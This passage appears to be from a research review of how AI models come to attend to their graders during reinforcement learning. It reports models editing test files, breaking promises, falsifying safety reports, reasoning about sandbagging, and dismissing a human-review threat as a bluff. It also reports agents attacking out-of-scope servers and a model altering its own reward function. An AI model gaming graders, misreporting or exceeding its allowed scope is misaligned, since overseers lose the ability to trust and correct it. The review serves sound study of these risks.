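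|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's 87% is close to the rate at which it broke promises before seeing any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The gap was also small early in training and large late in a second test, where the model could falsify a safety report.

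Better memory for the documents might explain part of the growth, because the late checkpoint mentioned their contents more often in its reasoning. The researchers repeated the style analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But this filter left very little data, keeping at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the evaluations. Reasoning length is a less likely explanation, since the gap also grew among answers of similar length.

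A harder objection is that a model that improves at programming may come to associate code with graders more than with users or executives. In its reasoning, o3 hardly ever mentioned any authority's preferences except the grader's. Højmark and colleagues suggest a test that sets the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely tied to code, but they haven't run it. The increase also appeared in tasks built around alignment dilemmas, which is some evidence against the objection, though the model was still writing code in those tasks.

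### After training on exploitable tests

The o3 checkpoints can't show which part of training caused the change. A comparison using two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, comes closer. Redwood Research had trained both on programming tasks where any solution that passed the tests earned reward, and both learned to edit the test files.

Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the originals the same documents. On short Python problems, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a habit of editing tests can't explain why the models switched between loops and comprehensions. Training on one way of exploiting a grader seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

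How easily this happens may depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less cheating than EleutherAI expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry cheating over from one problem to another, whereas gpt-oss models do.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments. The model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible programming tasks, but only slightly on two other benchmarks, one of which used short text tasks. Training the model beforehand to follow a constitution that forbade gaming evaluations didn't prevent it from learning to cheat at coding. Such results show how quickly exploits can spread, but we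 can't tell from a cheating rate alone whether a model is attending to the grader or using a set of learned tricks.

### Reasoning about graders

Models also write about their graders more as training goes on. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same stage of o3's training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task, such as whether hidden tests will run. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability evaluations. In one environment, it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

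Safety training had uneven effects on this reasoning. On an impossible coding task, the rate was 62.1% at the end of the capabilities stage and 58.3% in the released model. On the report-falsification task, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose, the rate of this reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether a drop means that the model stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down.

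*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a much simpler test. The prompt gives an instruction about which number to output, but also hints that disobeying it and outputting an odd number will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint consistently more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. It sometimes did so even when told that this would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

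Over training, the model increasingly followed hints that labelled a number "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow hints that labelled it "cost" or "loss". This suggests that it was responding to what the words mean and not just to a conspicuous number. A model that desired *low* loss would also avoid an answer that incurs a loss, so the result isn't evidence against such a desire. Testing for it would require a hint that disobeying the instruction leads to a lower loss.

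Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't always reveal growth. When Højmark and colleagues ran their style test this way, with the conflict in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 to 69 points between the early and late checkpoints, but the gap against OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. When they put the conflict in the developer or system instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. For GPT-5.5, a newer model, the gaps were 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour, but adding one line that hinted at a hidden purpose changed them to 9 and 5 points against it.

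The researchers think capable models recognise such a prompt as a test and then reason about what the tester wants to see. This is plausible, and some of the models' written reasoning supports it. But the researchers defend the document method partly on the grounds that it shows the growth they expected, which is a weak reason to trust it when the growth itself is in question. The checks on models with known aims are a better reason, although the prompt version also identified aims that the researchers had planted by instruction.

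### Specification gaming or reward optimization?

The phrase "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming and reward optimization, in which a system acts for the sake of the reward signal itself. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking seen in practice has been specification gaming, and he doesn't count models' written remarks about reward as proof of reward optimization.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a chance to change its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Rewarding smaller exploits step by step therefore didn't reliably produce a model that tampers with its reward.

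Recent incidents make the distinction harder to apply. Khursheed and colleagues point out that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite noting in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This goes well beyond writing special answers for a test, but it doesn't show that the agents would reliably choose reward over completing a task.

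The results with contrastive documents fall between the two. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour to match what it believed about the grader, which a model with a fixed trick would not do. But the style tests only require the model to choose between two equally good ways of doing the task, and in the promise test the copies that broke their word did so to finish the task. The model doesn't have to give up the task for reward in either test. The toy environment comes closer, since following the hint means giving the wrong answer. None of these tests gives the model a chance to tamper with the signal, so they don't meet the condition Turner set for being proved wrong.

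### What did training strengthen?

At this stage of o3's training, OpenAI was trying to make the model more capable, not to make it obey graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the observed rate of successful reward hacking remained very low across the training environments, which makes cheating a less likely explanation for the growth in the model's thinking about the grader. Such thinking may also raise reward without cheating, since a model that reasons about what hidden tests might check can cover more cases and write a better program. Either way, reinforcement learning strengthens attention to the grader for as long as that attention raises the average reward.

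Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence of this from Anthropic's probes of Claude Fable 5. The probes showed that the model represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit. This difference grew over training, as did reasoning about graders that the model didn't write down. When the researchers weakened the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, which is what one would expect if training tended to strengthen that representation because it raised reward.

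Passages from Anthropic's system card, quoted by a reader in the online discussion with Højmark and colleagues, describe the grader representation's effects on behaviour as mostly superficial, such as habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The representation was also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. So a representation of the grader can influence behaviour and earn reward without being an overriding desire for reward.

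This is a kind of gradual amplification, but it probably doesn't come from an error signal. The same reader suggests that the model learns concepts such as tests, evaluators and success criteria in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning strengthens them wherever they help. The different responses to "score" and "loss" fit this account, because an error estimate alone wouldn't depend on what the experimenter called the number. None of these experiments measured whether the model's estimate of its own error contributed to the amplification. Researchers could test this by suppressing value neurons or entropy neurons at each checkpoint and seeing whether the grader gap shrinks.

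Also, the model became more sensitive to reward, not to prediction loss. Next-token training on the documents was used only to change the model's beliefs, and the increase came from the reinforcement learning between checkpoints.

### Reward as an end or a means

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both terminal and instrumental seekers. Both would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed, so a larger gap in behaviour is no evidence for one over the other.

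Commenters on the toy environment disagreed about o3's motives. One argued that a schemer would avoid such a blatant exploit because it reveals misalignment, so the model was probably close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker. A researcher involved in the work replied that nobody can tell. The researcher said the model had little reason to hide, since it had not yet been through safety training and could reasonably expect that cheating on a toy problem wouldn't lead developers to retrain it heavily. Its reasoning was also so long and convoluted that it fitted almost any interpretation. The researcher still doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.
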